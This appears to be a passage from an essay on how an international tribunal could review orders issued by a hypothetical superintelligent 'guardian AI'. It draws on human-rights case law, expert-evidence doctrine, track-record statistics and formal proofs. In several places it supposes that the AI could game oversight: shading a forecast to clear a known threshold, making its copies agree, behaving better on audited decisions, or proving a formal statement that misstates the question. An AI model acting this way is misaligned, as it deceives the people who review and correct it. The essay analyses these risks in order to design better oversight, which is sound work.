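He had also complained that the seizure interfered with his property. Under the clause on controlling the use of property, the state alone judges what is necessary, so the judges checked only whether the seizure was lawful and had a proper purpose. They applied two standards of review to the same seizure because the states had worded the two clauses differently. The states that write the guardian AI's mandate could also choose the standard of review through their wording.

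### What widens and narrows the margin

A state has a narrower margin when it restricts something very important to the person concerned, such as her sexual life, or when it restricts political debate. It has a wider margin on economic policy, town planning and other general questions on which people in a democracy may reasonably differ. Technical difficulty and disagreement among the member states also widen the margin. A few rights allow no balancing, so no state may torture a prisoner, however useful it expects his answers to be.

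Lawyers usually divide the balancing, which they call proportionality, into four steps:

1. Does the restriction have a legitimate aim?
2. Does it help to achieve that aim?
3. Would a milder measure achieve the aim as well?
4. Is the benefit worth the harm to the right?

A wide margin mainly relaxes the third and fourth steps, which the Strasbourg judges often merge by asking whether the state struck a "fair balance". The third step usually needs the most technical knowledge, because the judge has to predict the effects of measures that nobody has tried.

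### Night flights at Heathrow

In 1993 the British government replaced its limit on the number of night flights at Heathrow Airport with a noise quota, so that airlines could choose between fewer loud aircraft and more quiet ones. Eight people living near the flight paths complained to Strasbourg that they could not sleep. One of them, Ruth Hatton, lived nearly 12 kilometres from the runway. Aircraft woke her at about four in the morning unless she wore earplugs, and her doctor prescribed antidepressants.

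In *Hatton and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2001), a seven-judge chamber of the European Court of Human Rights ruled for the residents by five votes to two. The chamber applied the third step strictly. States had to look for alternatives and pursue their aims in the way that burdened human rights least, according to a summary by InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law. The judges thought the government had not done the necessary research. It had not critically assessed how much night flights contributed to the economy, and its main sleep study, which measured 400 people, covered people woken by aircraft but not those who could not fall asleep in the first place.

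The government took the case to the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights, a panel of 17 judges that rehears important cases. In *Hatton and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2003), the government won on the right to home and private life by 12 votes to 5. The residents had argued for a narrow margin because sleep is so intimate. The judges applied the usual wide margin for general policy, so they asked only whether the government's solution struck a fair balance.

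The judges reached this result even though they could not establish whether the nights had become noisier. The two sides disagreed about whether to count flights or quota points, and the judges declined to choose. They also had no figures for what stopping particular flights would cost the economy, but thought it reasonable to assume that night flights had some economic value.

The judges could more easily assess how the government had made the decision. They held that it had to carry out appropriate studies but did not need full data on every aspect. The government had restricted night flights since 1962, and its policy was to set the rules for at most five years at a time so that each new scheme could take account of new research. It had published its proposals and the findings of the sleep study, and residents could comment on them and go to court if the government ignored their comments.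 The judges also took into account that people especially sensitive to noise, 2% to 3% by the study's estimate, could move away without losing money.

Five judges dissented. They objected that the government's claims about the economy relied on reports by the aviation industry, and that the majority took passengers' discomfort seriously while treating the residents' as subjective. They wrote that one purpose of human rights is to protect small minorities who differ from everyone else.

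Their complaint about the industry's reports would be stronger against a guardian AI that estimated the cost of its own ban, because the British government could at least have commissioned a rival study.

The residents won on another point, by 16 votes to 1. The Convention entitles people to an effective remedy in their own country, but British courts at the time could ask only whether the night-flight scheme was irrational or otherwise unlawful, not whether it was a justified limit on the right to home life. The Strasbourg judges were themselves willing to defer to the government, but they insisted that a national court be able to examine that second question.

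### Credit for a careful process

In *Animal Defenders International v. the United Kingdom* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights went further in giving a state credit for how it had made a decision. Animal Defenders International, a campaign group, wanted to show a television advertisement about the treatment of primates. British law banned political advertising on radio and television to stop rich groups from dominating public debate. The judges said the margin was narrow in principle because the ban restricted speech on a matter of public interest, but they upheld the ban by nine votes to eight.

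The majority gave considerable weight to how British institutions had examined the ban. A public committee had reviewed it in 1998, the government had consulted on it and disclosed its legal advice, and several specialist bodies had considered whether it was compatible with the Convention. Parliament then passed it without a dissenting vote, and two British courts examined its proportionality in detail. The majority held that, for a general rule of this kind, the central question was whether Parliament had stayed within its margin when it struck the balance, not whether it should have chosen a less restrictive rule.

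The group objected that the political parties in Parliament benefited from the ban, because they received free broadcasts and campaigners did not. A legislature can debate a rule carefully and still favour its own members. Voorhoof (2013), in *European Court of Human Rights*, called the judgment controversial and contrasted it with the Court's earlier cases on political advertising. In 2001, for example, the Court had found that Switzerland violated free expression by keeping a very similar advertisement off television.

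Careful debate in Parliament shows more than a well-written set of reasons would, because opponents of the ban had several chances to find its faults and the people who would have to live under it were represented. A guardian AI could imitate this by having a thousand copies of itself argue for and against an order and publishing the transcript. But the copies might all make the same mistake, and none of them would go hungry or suffer from the heat. To earn comparable credit, the guardian AI would have to consult people who could tell it something new and whose objections could change the order.

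### Critics and defenders

The legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti argued in *Margin of Appreciation, Consensus, and Universal Standards* (1999) that judges should defer only where a policy affects the whole population in much the same way, because voters can then protect themselves at the next election. If a majority burdens a minority that cannot outvote it, an outside court should look closely. On this view, the judges in *Hatton* should probably have been stricter, since a fairly small group lost sleep for the convenience of everyone else.

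George Letsas complained in *Two Concepts of the Margin of Appreciation* (2006) that the judges use the phrase to mean two things. Sometimes it means only that a state may limit a right for a good reason, which adds nothing to the Convention. At other times it means that an international court should hold back because a national body ought to decide. He particularly disliked the judges' reliance on consensus among countries, because people need rights most when the majority is prejudiced against them, and most countries may share that prejudice.

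The judges have also been inconsistent about consensus among states. Most states tolerated Handyside's book, but this did not help him. In *Animal Defenders*, 19 of the 34 states examined banned paid political advertising in some form, and the judges treated the variety of national rules as a reason to give Britain more discretion.

Róbert Spano, an Icelandic judge who was the Court's president from 2020 to 2022, defended the newer approach in *The Future of the European Court of Human Rights* (2018). He thinks states must earn deference by having their courts and parliaments apply the Convention seriously. The prospect that the Court will leave their conclusions alone gives them a reason to do so, and most people then get protection at home without needing an international court. He insists that this depends on independent national courts, so a government that controls its judges cannot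 claim the same deference.

Spano's argument only partly answers Letsas, because an honest national court can share its society's prejudice. The argument also works less well for a guardian AI, which could complete a careful process as easily as it writes good reasons.

### Pressure from the states under review

The states have tried to widen their margin. Protocol 15, in force since 1 August 2021, added a sentence to the Convention's preamble saying that the states have the primary responsibility for securing rights and enjoy a margin of appreciation, subject to the Court's supervision. The judges had said this since *Handyside*, so the change was mostly a signal to the Court.

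The dispute then moved to migration. In May 2025 the leaders of nine EU countries, including Denmark and Italy, published a letter complaining that the Court had interpreted the Convention too broadly in cases about expelling foreign criminals. At a conference in Strasbourg that December, ministers called for a common approach, as Kanstinger (2026) recounts in *Committee of Ministers*. On 15 May 2026 the foreign ministers of all 46 states adopted the Chișinău Declaration by consensus. The Council of Europe presented it as firm support for the Convention and the Court, while the British foreign secretary had promised "an updated interpretation" of two of the Convention's articles, according to the Solicitors Journal's *The Chișinău Political Declaration*.

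Under the declaration, as summarised by EIN, a British information service on immigration law, the Court should replace a national court's balancing with its own only for "strong reasons" if the national court followed Strasbourg's case law. The Court had already used this formula. An earlier Council of Europe draft contained it without mentioning national security at that point. A revised draft added that national authorities have a wide margin in security matters and are better placed to assess the evidence.

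Needleman (2026) explains in *The Chișinău Declaration* that the declaration does not bind the judges or amend the Convention, but it carries political weight. BIICL's *The Chisinau Declaration on the ECHR and Migration* predicts that governments will cite it when they defend cases. A critic on Verfassungsblog (2026) argues that the declaration does not engage properly with the Court's case law, including on national security.

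Some researchers have tried to measure whether earlier pressure worked. Mikael Madsen's *Rebalancing European Human Rights* (2018) found that the Court's judges referred to the margin and related ideas more often after a 2012 conference in Brighton, where governments had called for more restraint. Øyvind Stiansen and Erik Voeten's *Backlash and Judicial Restraint* (2020) found that the Court had become more restrained mainly towards established democracies, some of which had been its loudest critics.

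In *Walking Back Human Rights in Europe?* (2020), Laurence Helfer and Erik Voeten found that dissenting judges increasingly accused the majority of quietly cutting back earlier protection. Alec Stone Sweet and colleagues replied that these accusations do not prove the majority did so. Counting violations would not settle the matter either, because national courts may have improved and people may have brought weaker cases, both of which would lower the number. The evidence for some increase in deference is reasonably good, but it does not show how much of the increase was justified.

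The tribunal would depend on states for its budget and appointments, and the same states would bring the appeals. They would press the tribunal to be stricter with the guardian AI, whereas they press the Strasbourg judges to be more lenient with states. States that felt safer because of the guardian AI's orders might press the tribunal to be more lenient with it.

### Who should get the margin

In Strasbourg, the state defends its own decision, and the reasons for the margin all favour the state. It has an electorate and local knowledge, its officials have studied the subject, and its courts have usually examined the complaint already. When a state appeals against a decision by the guardian AI, some of these reasons favour the state and others favour the AI.

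| Reason for leaving a margin | Guardian AI | Appealing country |
|---|---|---|
| It answers to voters | No | Yes, but only to its own |
| It knows local conditions | It may have better data, but it has no place in the society | Yes |
| It understands a technically complex subject | Yes, better than anyone | Much less well |
| A court has already examined its decision | No, unless the mandate creates a lower court | Only if its own courts have reviewed the spraying plan |

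The judges therefore have reason to give weight to the guardian AI's forecast, but not to its view of how many heat deaths a country should accept to avoid a risk of famine. The country has a better claim to decide that, so the tribunal could give the guardian AI a margin on facts and the country a margin on values. The judges need not defer completely on either. The Strasbourg judges still require a state to have relied on "an acceptable assessment of the relevant facts", and the tribunal should require at least as much of the guardian AI.

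Benvenisti's argument helps explain why the country's margin on values is limited. Its voters can decide how much heat they will endure to save money, because they bear both the heat and the cost. But suppose most of the harvest that depends on the monsoon is in neighbouring countries. The farmers there cannot vote in the spraying country's elections, and its parliament has no special standing to decide what risk they should run. The states may have created the guardian AI to prevent one country from imposing such a risk on another.

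The tribunal could hear those neighbours directly. In *Hatton*, the Grand Chamber received comments from British Airways and Friends of the Earth, although neither was a party. If the neighbouring governments said they would accept a small risk in return for a guaranteed supply of grain, the judges would learn how those governments weigh the risk against the benefit, which atmospheric models don't include.

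People can also hide a value judgement inside a technical measure. The British government's noise figures described an average resident, so they barely reflected the most sensitive 2% to 3%. Whether the nights had become worse also depended partly on whether one counted flights or quota points. The guardian AI would face many similar choices. It might count deaths or years of life lost, for instance, and an old man's death in a heat wave counts for less under the second measure. The judges should not defer on such choices just because they appear in a technical report. They could ask the guardian AI to present its results under several measures and decide for themselves which one the mandate supports.

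The last row of the table is a problem for the whole comparison. The Strasbourg judges can show restraint partly because a national court is supposed to have examined the case closely, and in *Hatton* they found a violation because no national court had been able to do so. The tribunal would be the first and only court to review the ban, so if it showed the same restraint, no court would have examined closely whether the ban was justified.

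### When "necessary" depends on the forecast

Even if the tribunal divides the margin in this way, the forecast may still decide the case. Suppose, using invented figures, that heat will kill 200,000 people if nobody sprays. Full spraying would prevent all of these deaths, and half as much would prevent half of them. A failed monsoon would kill 5 million people.

The table shows the expected deaths under three forecasts of the chance that the monsoon fails. The first comes from the guardian AI and the second from the country's scientists. The third uses the guardian AI's figure for full spraying but a lower one for half spraying.

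| Forecast (full spraying / half) | Ban | Half the spraying | Full spraying | Fewest deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian AI: 10% / 3% | 200,000 | 250,000 | 500,000 | Ban |
| Country's scientists: 1% / 0.2% | 200,000 | 110,000 | 50,000 | Full spraying |
| Mixed: 10% / 1% | 200,000 | 150,000 | 500,000 | Half the spraying |

The ban is necessary if the guardian AI's figures are right, but under the mixed figures it fails the third step of proportionality, because a milder order would save 50,000 more lives. The two forecasts differ only in whether half the spraying carries a 3% or a 1% risk. The judges have no way to tell which is right, however many arguments about rights they read, so they have to take the number from somebody else.

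The judges' values affect the choice more under some forecasts than others. Suppose they decide that a famine death counts twice as much as a heat death, because the spraying would impose the famine on people who had no say. The ban is still the best option on the guardian AI's figures, and full spraying is still the best on the country's. On the mixed figures, the ban and half the spraying are now equally good. On the country's figures, the judges would choose the ban only if they gave a famine death more than ten times the weight of a heat death, which would be hard to defend.

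The judges could use this to depend less on the guardian AI. The country can supply the number of heat deaths from its own records, and the judges can decide how to weigh heat deaths against deaths from a monsoon failure before they see any forecast. If they weigh these deaths equally, half the spraying is better than the ban as long as its risk of causing a monsoon failure is below 2%. The parties could then focus their arguments on whether the risk is below that threshold.

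But if the guardian AI learned the threshold first, it could simply report 3%. The tribunal should therefore require it to submit its forecast before the judges announce how they will weigh the deaths. A superintelligent system might guess the threshold anyway, but a forecast it had already published for farmers or insurers would be harder for it to adjust.

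## Choosing between experts: lay judges and expert evidence

If judges cannot work out for themselves whether half the spraying carries a 3% or a 1% risk of famine, they have to take the figure from an expert. For the same reason, they are badly placed to judge which expert is right.

Courts call experts because jurors lack their knowledge, but when two experts contradict each other, the jurors need that same knowledge to choose between them. Learned Hand, later a widely admired American judge, described this problem in 1901 and wanted courts to take advice from neutral experts instead. The legal scholar Saks (2023) calls the problem the "expert dilemma", and thinks that relying on the witnesses' credibility is "more of an illusion than a solution". Litigants make the problem worse by choosing witnesses who agree with them. *Trials & tribulations*, an essay on science in the courts, notes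 that the US Supreme Court complained as early as 1858 that opposite opinions from supposed experts "may be obtained in any amount".

In *Scientific expert testimony and intellectual due process* (1998), Brewer imagines two groups of mathematicians who disagree about whether Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem. Each group has heard the other's reasons and remains unconvinced, so twelve people who are not mathematicians listen to both and decide. Hardly anyone would trust their verdict, yet American courts settle scientific disputes in much the same way. Brewer argues that people who don't understand the science choose between experts by their credentials, reputation and manner, and that this is an arbitrary way to find the truth. He thinks that legal systems are committed to a principle he calls intellectual due process, which forbids such arbitrary reasoning, and that they often violate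 it.

Brewer's mathematicians are roughly equals, but in the spraying case everybody in the courtroom knows that the guardian AI is more capable than the country's scientists. If the judges only had to pick the greater expert, they would always pick the guardian AI, but they need to know whether it is right and honest about this monsoon.

### Evidence that a novice can use

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, was less pessimistic than Brewer. He listed five kinds of evidence that a novice could use to choose between two experts:

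- the arguments they give for their own views and against each other's;
- agreement from other experts;
- assessments by people who know the field, including formal qualifications;
- signs of interest or bias;
- their track records.

A novice can use these signs without understanding the science. She needs only one that appears more often on the side of the expert who is right, so Brewer's charge of arbitrariness fails wherever such a sign exists. It is unclear whether any of them would exist in a dispute with a guardian AI.

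**Arguments.** Goldman calls a claim "esoteric" if only experts can check it, and "exoteric" if a novice can. Most of a monsoon forecast is esoteric, but a novice may still learn something from watching the experts argue. If one expert rebuts every point and the other leaves objections unanswered, she can infer that the first knows more and is therefore probably right. Goldman adds that quick and polished answers are a poor guide, because a witness can train to give them.

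The judges gain nothing by applying this inference to the guardian AI, because they would conclude only that the AI knows more, which they knew before anyone spoke.

**Agreement.** Suppose an expert, X, believes that the monsoon would fail, and a second expert, Y, agrees. X's belief supports the forecast by some likelihood ratio, in this case how much more often X would believe it if it were true than if it were false. To find out what Y adds, Goldman multiplies that ratio by

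P(Y agrees | X believes it and it is true) ÷ P(Y agrees | X believes it and it is false).

If Y is a disciple who believes whatever X believes, both probabilities are 1 and so is their ratio. Y's agreement then adds nothing to the evidence from X's belief, and neither would the agreement of a thousand more disciples. The same is true if Y follows X only 80% of the time, as long as he is just as likely to follow X when X is wrong as when X is right. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Y's agreement adds evidence only if he had some chance of noticing any mistake X made, for instance because he ran his own experiment or checked X's reasons for faults.

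A copy of the guardian AI that works from the same data is close to a perfect disciple, so a million copies confirming the forecast should count as only one witness. AI systems from other developers may not be much more independent, because language models often make the same mistakes. A human climatologist who cannot follow the guardian AI's model but endorses the forecast because of the AI's reputation is also a disciple. The judges should therefore ask every expert who supports the forecast what she checked that could have shown it was wrong.

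Copies of the guardian AI are more useful to the judges when they disagree. The tribunal could put the same question to several copies, describing the case in the country's words to some and in the guardian AI's words to others. Suppose, for example, that the copies disagreed on 30% of the questions the guardian AI gets wrong and 1% of those it gets right. A disagreement would then be evidence of error with a likelihood ratio of 30. The judges would have to run the copies themselves, because the guardian AI could arrange for its copies to agree if it knew the purpose of the test.

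**Qualifications.** Goldman treats qualifications as another form of agreement, because examiners certify people who have mastered the methods and facts the examiners accept. Professors can certify a climatologist because they know at least as much as she does. Human examiners could test the guardian AI only on questions whose answers they already knew or would later learn, which would be a test of its track record. A certificate from another AI system would be good evidence only to the extent that the system was independent.

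**Interests.** Judges can assess an expert's interests without knowing any science, and those interests can matter a good deal. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by non-profit organisations had unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The gap may partly reflect which drugs the companies chose to study, but a reader has good reason to give less weight to a favourable report that a drug company paid for.

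The country's scientists work for a government that wants to spray, and judges know how to allow for that. The guardian AI has no salary or shares, and its goals may be unknown. Judges can only look at what it would gain from an order, such as more power over weather satellites. Goldman points out that if a bias affects a whole field, the other experts will share it and their agreement will be worth less. Copies of the guardian AI would share any bias that came from its training.

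### *Daubert* and the judges who apply it

American judges start screening experts before they testify. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), two families claimed that a morning sickness medicine had caused birth defects in their children. The Supreme Court ruled that federal trial judges must keep unreliable science out of court. Since 1923, the main question had been whether other scientists generally accepted the expert's method. *Daubert* made this one of four questions. *Trust Me I'm a Doctor* (Coscia, 2020) paraphrases them as whether anyone can test the theory, whether it has been through peer review or publication, how often the method goes wrong, and whether others in the field generally accept it.

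A testable theory is falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would show it to be wrong. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting in part, wrote that he was at a loss to know what falsifiability had to do with a theory's scientific status, and he suspected that other judges would be too.

*Asking the gatekeepers* (Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues, 2001) reports a survey of a representative sample of 400 state court judges. An overwhelming majority supported their role as gatekeepers, but only 5% clearly understood falsifiability and only 4% clearly understood error rates. The judges gave more weight to general acceptance than to the other criteria.

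Other researchers describe similar habits. *The Hidden Daubert Factor* (2014) cites studies in which judges used error rates less often than the other questions, and Beecher-Monas (2000), in *The Heuristics of Intellectual Due Process*, argues that many judges ignore the scientific part of the task. Still, Jurs reports in *The Gatekeeper's Toolbox* that researchers saw signs of tighter standards after *Daubert*, which encouraged litigants to challenge more experts. Judges can evidently exclude more experts without understanding the test any better, but they may then exclude some of the wrong ones.

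Koehler (2019) suggests that judges seek guidance from the wider scientific community, because whether an error rate is low enough or a laboratory's controls are sound is a scientific question. This is sensible for fingerprints, but the guardian AI has no peers, so a tribunal could not use peer review or general acceptance to assess its forecasts. The tribunal would have to rely on whether anyone can test a forecast and how often such forecasts fail, the two criteria that judges in the survey understood worst.

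The survey is about 25 years old, and a tribunal with a dozen members could train them far better than a country can train thousands of judges. No course would enable them to check the guardian AI's atmospheric model, but an intelligent lawyer can learn in an afternoon what an error rate is.

### Pulp mills and whales

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which decides disputes between states, handled scientific evidence in two very different ways within four years.

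In *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina complained that Uruguay had breached a treaty by authorising pulp mills on the river between them. The ICJ held that Uruguay had violated its duty to notify Argentina but not its duty to prevent pollution. Both countries had scientists speak as counsel rather than as witnesses, so nobody could cross-examine them. International Law Observer's *ICJ delivers judgment in Pulp Mills dispute* notes that the majority was concerned about this practice. The majority still weighed the evidence without calling any experts.

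Two of the judges dissented from the ruling on pollution. *Joint Dissenting Opinion of Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma* (2010) says that no ordinary court could tell without expert help whether to model a river in two dimensions or three, or how phosphorus might lead to an algal bloom. The two judges accused their colleagues of asking "a few token questions" and then falling back on the burden of proof. Argentina had to prove its claims, and the majority found its evidence insufficient on one point after another. A court that cannot follow the evidence can always reach a decision this way, but the decision then depends on which side had to prove its case.

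The judges had much better evidence in the ICJ's *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014). The 1946 whaling convention allows states to license killing whales "for purposes of scientific research", and Australia argued that Japan's Antarctic programme did not qualify. Scientists testified as witnesses, and opposing lawyers cross-examined them.

The ICJ declined to settle any question of scientific or whaling policy, or even to define scientific research. It asked whether the programme's design and conduct were reasonable in relation to its own stated aims, a test that resembles hard-look review. Japan's figures did not fit together:

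| | Yearly target | Whales killed |
|---|---|---|
| Minke whales | about 850 | 853 in the first season, 103 in 2012–13 |
| Fin whales | 50 | 18 in seven seasons |
| Humpback whales | 50 | none |

Japan had set a target for minke whales roughly double that of an earlier programme with much the same aims. By its own calculations, the targets for the other two species were too small to answer its research questions. When its hunters fell far short, it kept the targets and maintained that the smaller catch could still give meaningful results. There was no sign that Japan had studied whether it could kill fewer whales and use other methods more. After killing about 3,600 minke whales, it could point to two peer-reviewed papers, neither about the programme's objectives. The judges held by twelve votes to four that the permits were unlawful and ordered Japan to revoke them.

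Experts from both sides agreed that Japan's method of choosing how many minke whales to take lacked transparency. When an expert concedes a point that hurts the side that called him, even judges who know nothing about whales have good reason to believe him. Scientists who appear as counsel are unlikely to make such concessions.

*The ICJ Whaling Case* criticises the judges for adopting a definition of science while claiming not to. Judging a sample size unreasonable requires some idea of what good research looks like. The paper argues that the judges should have interpreted "scientific research" openly, using evidence from experts whom the ICJ was entitled to call on its own initiative. The objection is fair, but most of the faults the judges found were contradictions within Japan's plans and conduct, which took little science to see.

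A guardian AI would be unlikely to publish a plan that contradicts itself, but its conduct is harder to explain away if someone independent can observe it. If it took over weather satellites to watch the monsoon and then pointed them at government offices, the judges could see that this did not match its stated aim.

### Experts who work for the court

Al-Khasawneh and Simma would have preferred the ICJ to appoint its own experts. Its statute allows this at any stage, and its rules let both sides comment on the experts' report. In the *Corfu Channel* case in 1948, the court sent three naval experts to find out whether Albania could have seen ships laying mines off its coast. *Declaration of Judge Yusuf* added that an official report would have given the parties more confidence in how the ICJ evaluated their evidence.

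Panels at the World Trade Organization regularly consult experts, usually three to six. The experts first answer questions in writing and then meet the panel and both parties, who can comment on the reports and ask about the underlying concepts. In a dispute over genetically modified food, the panel consulted experts even though the parties had agreed that it didn't need any.

American federal judges may appoint their own experts but seldom do. In a Federal Judicial Center survey from the early 1990s, only about a fifth of the judges who replied had ever appointed one, and when they had, the outcome nearly always matched the expert's advice. That could mean the experts were right, or that the judges had simply deferred to them. Appointing a neutral expert avoids the problem of witnesses paid by one side, but a judge who could not choose between two experts is no better able to check a third.

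Assessors sit beside the judge instead of testifying. An English judge hearing a ship collision case, for example, can sit with experienced mariners who advise on seamanship but have no vote. Assessors help the judge understand the evidence as she hears it, but they may advise her in private, where neither side can correct them.

Robert Jennings, a former president of the ICJ, disclosed that the court had often employed mapmakers, hydrographers and other specialists without telling the parties. According to the court's registrar, these specialists join the staff temporarily under an oath of confidentiality, and their conclusions never become public. Al-Khasawneh and Simma call them "experts fantômes", or ghost experts, and would accept their use only on minor points.

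A tribunal could acquire a ghost expert without meaning to. If a judge asks an AI assistant to summarise the forecast, what the assistant leaves out may influence her more than anything in the hearing. If the assistant is also related to the guardian AI, one of the parties has in effect advised her in private. The tribunal should therefore disclose which AI systems its members use and give both sides the summaries.

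In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed a more ambitious arrangement, later known as the science court. Scientists on each side of a public dispute would present their case and question each other before a panel of scientists from other fields. The panel would publish its findings on the facts and leave policy to politicians. An American government task force recommended an experiment in 1976, but plans to try the idea on a dispute over power lines in Minnesota were never carried out. Critics doubted that anyone could cleanly separate the facts from the values. The Heathrow case lends their doubt some support, because the noise depended partly on whether one counted flights or quota points.

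Scientists on a panel like this could help the tribunal with rainfall records or the history of volcanic eruptions, but they could not follow the guardian AI's model much further than the judges could. This is one reason researchers have experimented with debate between AI systems as an alternative.

### What a track record can prove

Goldman thought track records might be a novice's best evidence, because some claims that only experts can judge at first can later be checked by anyone. In 2000 an ordinary person could not tell whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing in the street there on that day will be able to tell. If an astronomer keeps getting such predictions right, people can trust her next one without learning any astronomy.

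The number of checked answers they need follows from a short calculation. Suppose the guardian AI is wrong in a share *p* of its decisions, and auditors check *n* of them at random. The chance that they find no mistakes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At the usual 95% confidence level, a clean audit rules out every error rate for which this chance would be below 5%. The highest rate it does not rule out is therefore the one for which

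(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

(The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.) This gives the earlier figure of 300 clean decisions for an error rate below 1%. If the auditors find one mistake, they need to check about 475 decisions in total. The last column assumes that one team of auditors needs a month for each decision.

| Claimed error rate | Decisions to check, with no mistakes | Time for one team |
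|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 30 | 2.5 years |
| Below 1% | 300 | 25 years |
| Below 0.1% | 3,000 | 250 years |
| Below one in a million | 3 million | 250,000 years |

More teams would shorten this, but the calculation also assumes that the decisions are independent and that the guardian AI does not change. Correct forecasts for 300 rain gauges in one monsoon season should count as closer to one success than to 300, because the same weather system brings rain to all of them. After a major update, the old record may describe a system that no longer exists. A system that could tell which decisions the auditors would check might also take more care over those.

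Measuring an expert's error rate also requires someone who knows the right answers. In *Up to the Courts*, an article on forensic evidence, the federal judge Jed Rakoff recalls asking an expert witness for the error rate of his method. The witness said it was zero, because the defendant had been convicted in every case he had testified in. But his testimony may have helped convict those defendants, so the convictions could not show that he had been right. For the same reason, the guardian AI could not cite the tribunal's past approvals as proof of its own accuracy.

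Auditors who know less than the guardian AI will also miss some of its mistakes. If they would notice only half of them, the limit becomes 6 ÷ *n*, and 300 clean audits support only the claim that the error rate is below 2%. The share they would miss is hard to measure, because that again requires knowing the right answers. For decisions beyond human understanding, it could be close to 100%, and a clean audit would then be almost no evidence that the AI had decided correctly.

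Orders against catastrophes are too rare to provide a useful track record. If the guardian AI issued two a year, collecting 300 would take 150 years, even if it became clear each time whether the order had been needed. The tribunal could instead look for related questions whose answers nobody has seen yet. Stalagmites, for example, preserve a rough chemical record of past monsoons. The guardian AI could predict how the rains changed after twenty ancient eruptions, and a laboratory could then cut open a newly found stalagmite to check. Twenty correct answers would put the error rate on such questions below about 14%. But an eruption is not quite the same as years of deliberate spraying, so the judges would still have to decide how far the result carries over.

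A good record, where one exists, makes appeals harder to win, because judges who accept that the guardian AI is right 99% of the time need much stronger evidence to reverse it. The country might then lose its appeal because the guardian AI was right about 300 other matters. The judges could not learn from the record why the monsoon should fail, or whether this was the one case in a hundred that the guardian AI had got wrong.

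## AI advocates and checkable proofs before a weaker judge

A good track record would not show the judges that the guardian AI is right about this monsoon. But they could check its answers to some questions directly, even if they could never have found those answers themselves.

Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 by trying each prime number in turn takes 24 attempts, because the smaller factor, 89, is the 24th prime. Confirming that the factors are 89 and 97 takes one multiplication. If the two factors have hundreds of digits each, the search can be too hard for any computer in the world, while the multiplication still takes a fraction of a second.

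Anyone can check a factorization by multiplying the factors, without trusting whoever found them or knowing how they did it. If the guardian AI can give an answer in this form, the judges can check it without relying on the guardian AI, however large the capability gap.

An AI advocate could give a weaker judge checkable proof of some of its claims. If it says a laboratory is growing a dangerous virus, it can tell inspectors which freezer to open. If it says the country's spraying plan contradicts itself, it can cite the two pages. Claims that something exists are usually the easiest to check, because one example is enough. But no single example can show that every milder measure would fail, since that claim also covers measures nobody has thought of.

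### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians use proofs to establish claims about every possible case, and computers can check those proofs. In the programming language Lean, an author writes out each step of a proof, and a program checks that the step follows from the earlier ones. The reader has to trust the program but not the author.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased AI model. They cover 372 families of related results, and the model was given roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI claimed full solutions in 63% of the families and special cases in another 27% (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026). About 42% came with a complete Lean proof.

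OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. These 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the 722, but the overall error rate was unknown because mathematicians had barely started reading the rest.

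Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) collects later assessments. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worried about the results that had no Lean proof, which were more than half of the total. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript about one of his favourite problems.

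That colleague was in much the same position as a judge reading the guardian AI's forecast, although he was an expert in the subject. A Lean proof would have let him confirm the result without following the argument. Sutherland also wanted OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model had failed to solve. A tribunal should likewise ask for the guardian AI's failed proof attempts, since a list of successes doesn't show how often it fails.

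### What a formal proof leaves open

Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from the assumptions in a formal statement, but not that the statement means what people wanted to ask. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had confirmed that OpenAI's formal statements matched the original problems.

Suppose the tribunal asks whether any milder order would prevent the famine, and the guardian AI submits a valid Lean proof that none would. The formal statement defines "milder order" by a list of forty measures, which includes spraying half as much but leaves out stopping two months before the rains. The guardian AI has proved something true that does not answer the tribunal's question. If the formal statement's assumptions contradicted each other, the AI could prove any conclusion it wanted, because anything follows from a contradiction.

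The judges can reduce this risk by having their own experts write the formal statement before the guardian AI starts the proof. The statement is usually far shorter than the proof, so a lawyer and a mathematician could go through it line by line. They would still have to turn words like "milder" into exact definitions, which is a question of law, and a careless definition could determine the outcome of the case.

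Another risk is that the explanation that comes with a formal proof may describe a different argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with a small example. A user gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, a proof that relied on a wrong factorisation,

x³ − x² − x + 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1)²,

and asked for the same argument in Lean. The model produced a valid Lean proof using the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The Lean program accepted it, although the user's own proof was wrong.

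They found a similar mismatch in one of OpenAI's most prominent results. In September 2026 the company announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for moving fluids always have well-behaved solutions. One estimate in the written proof requires control over four extra derivatives, or rates of change, of a certain function. The closest Lean version requires five, so it proves something weaker, and by a different method. Bastounis and colleagues say the Lean proof doesn't show that the written proof is right, but they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen believes the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

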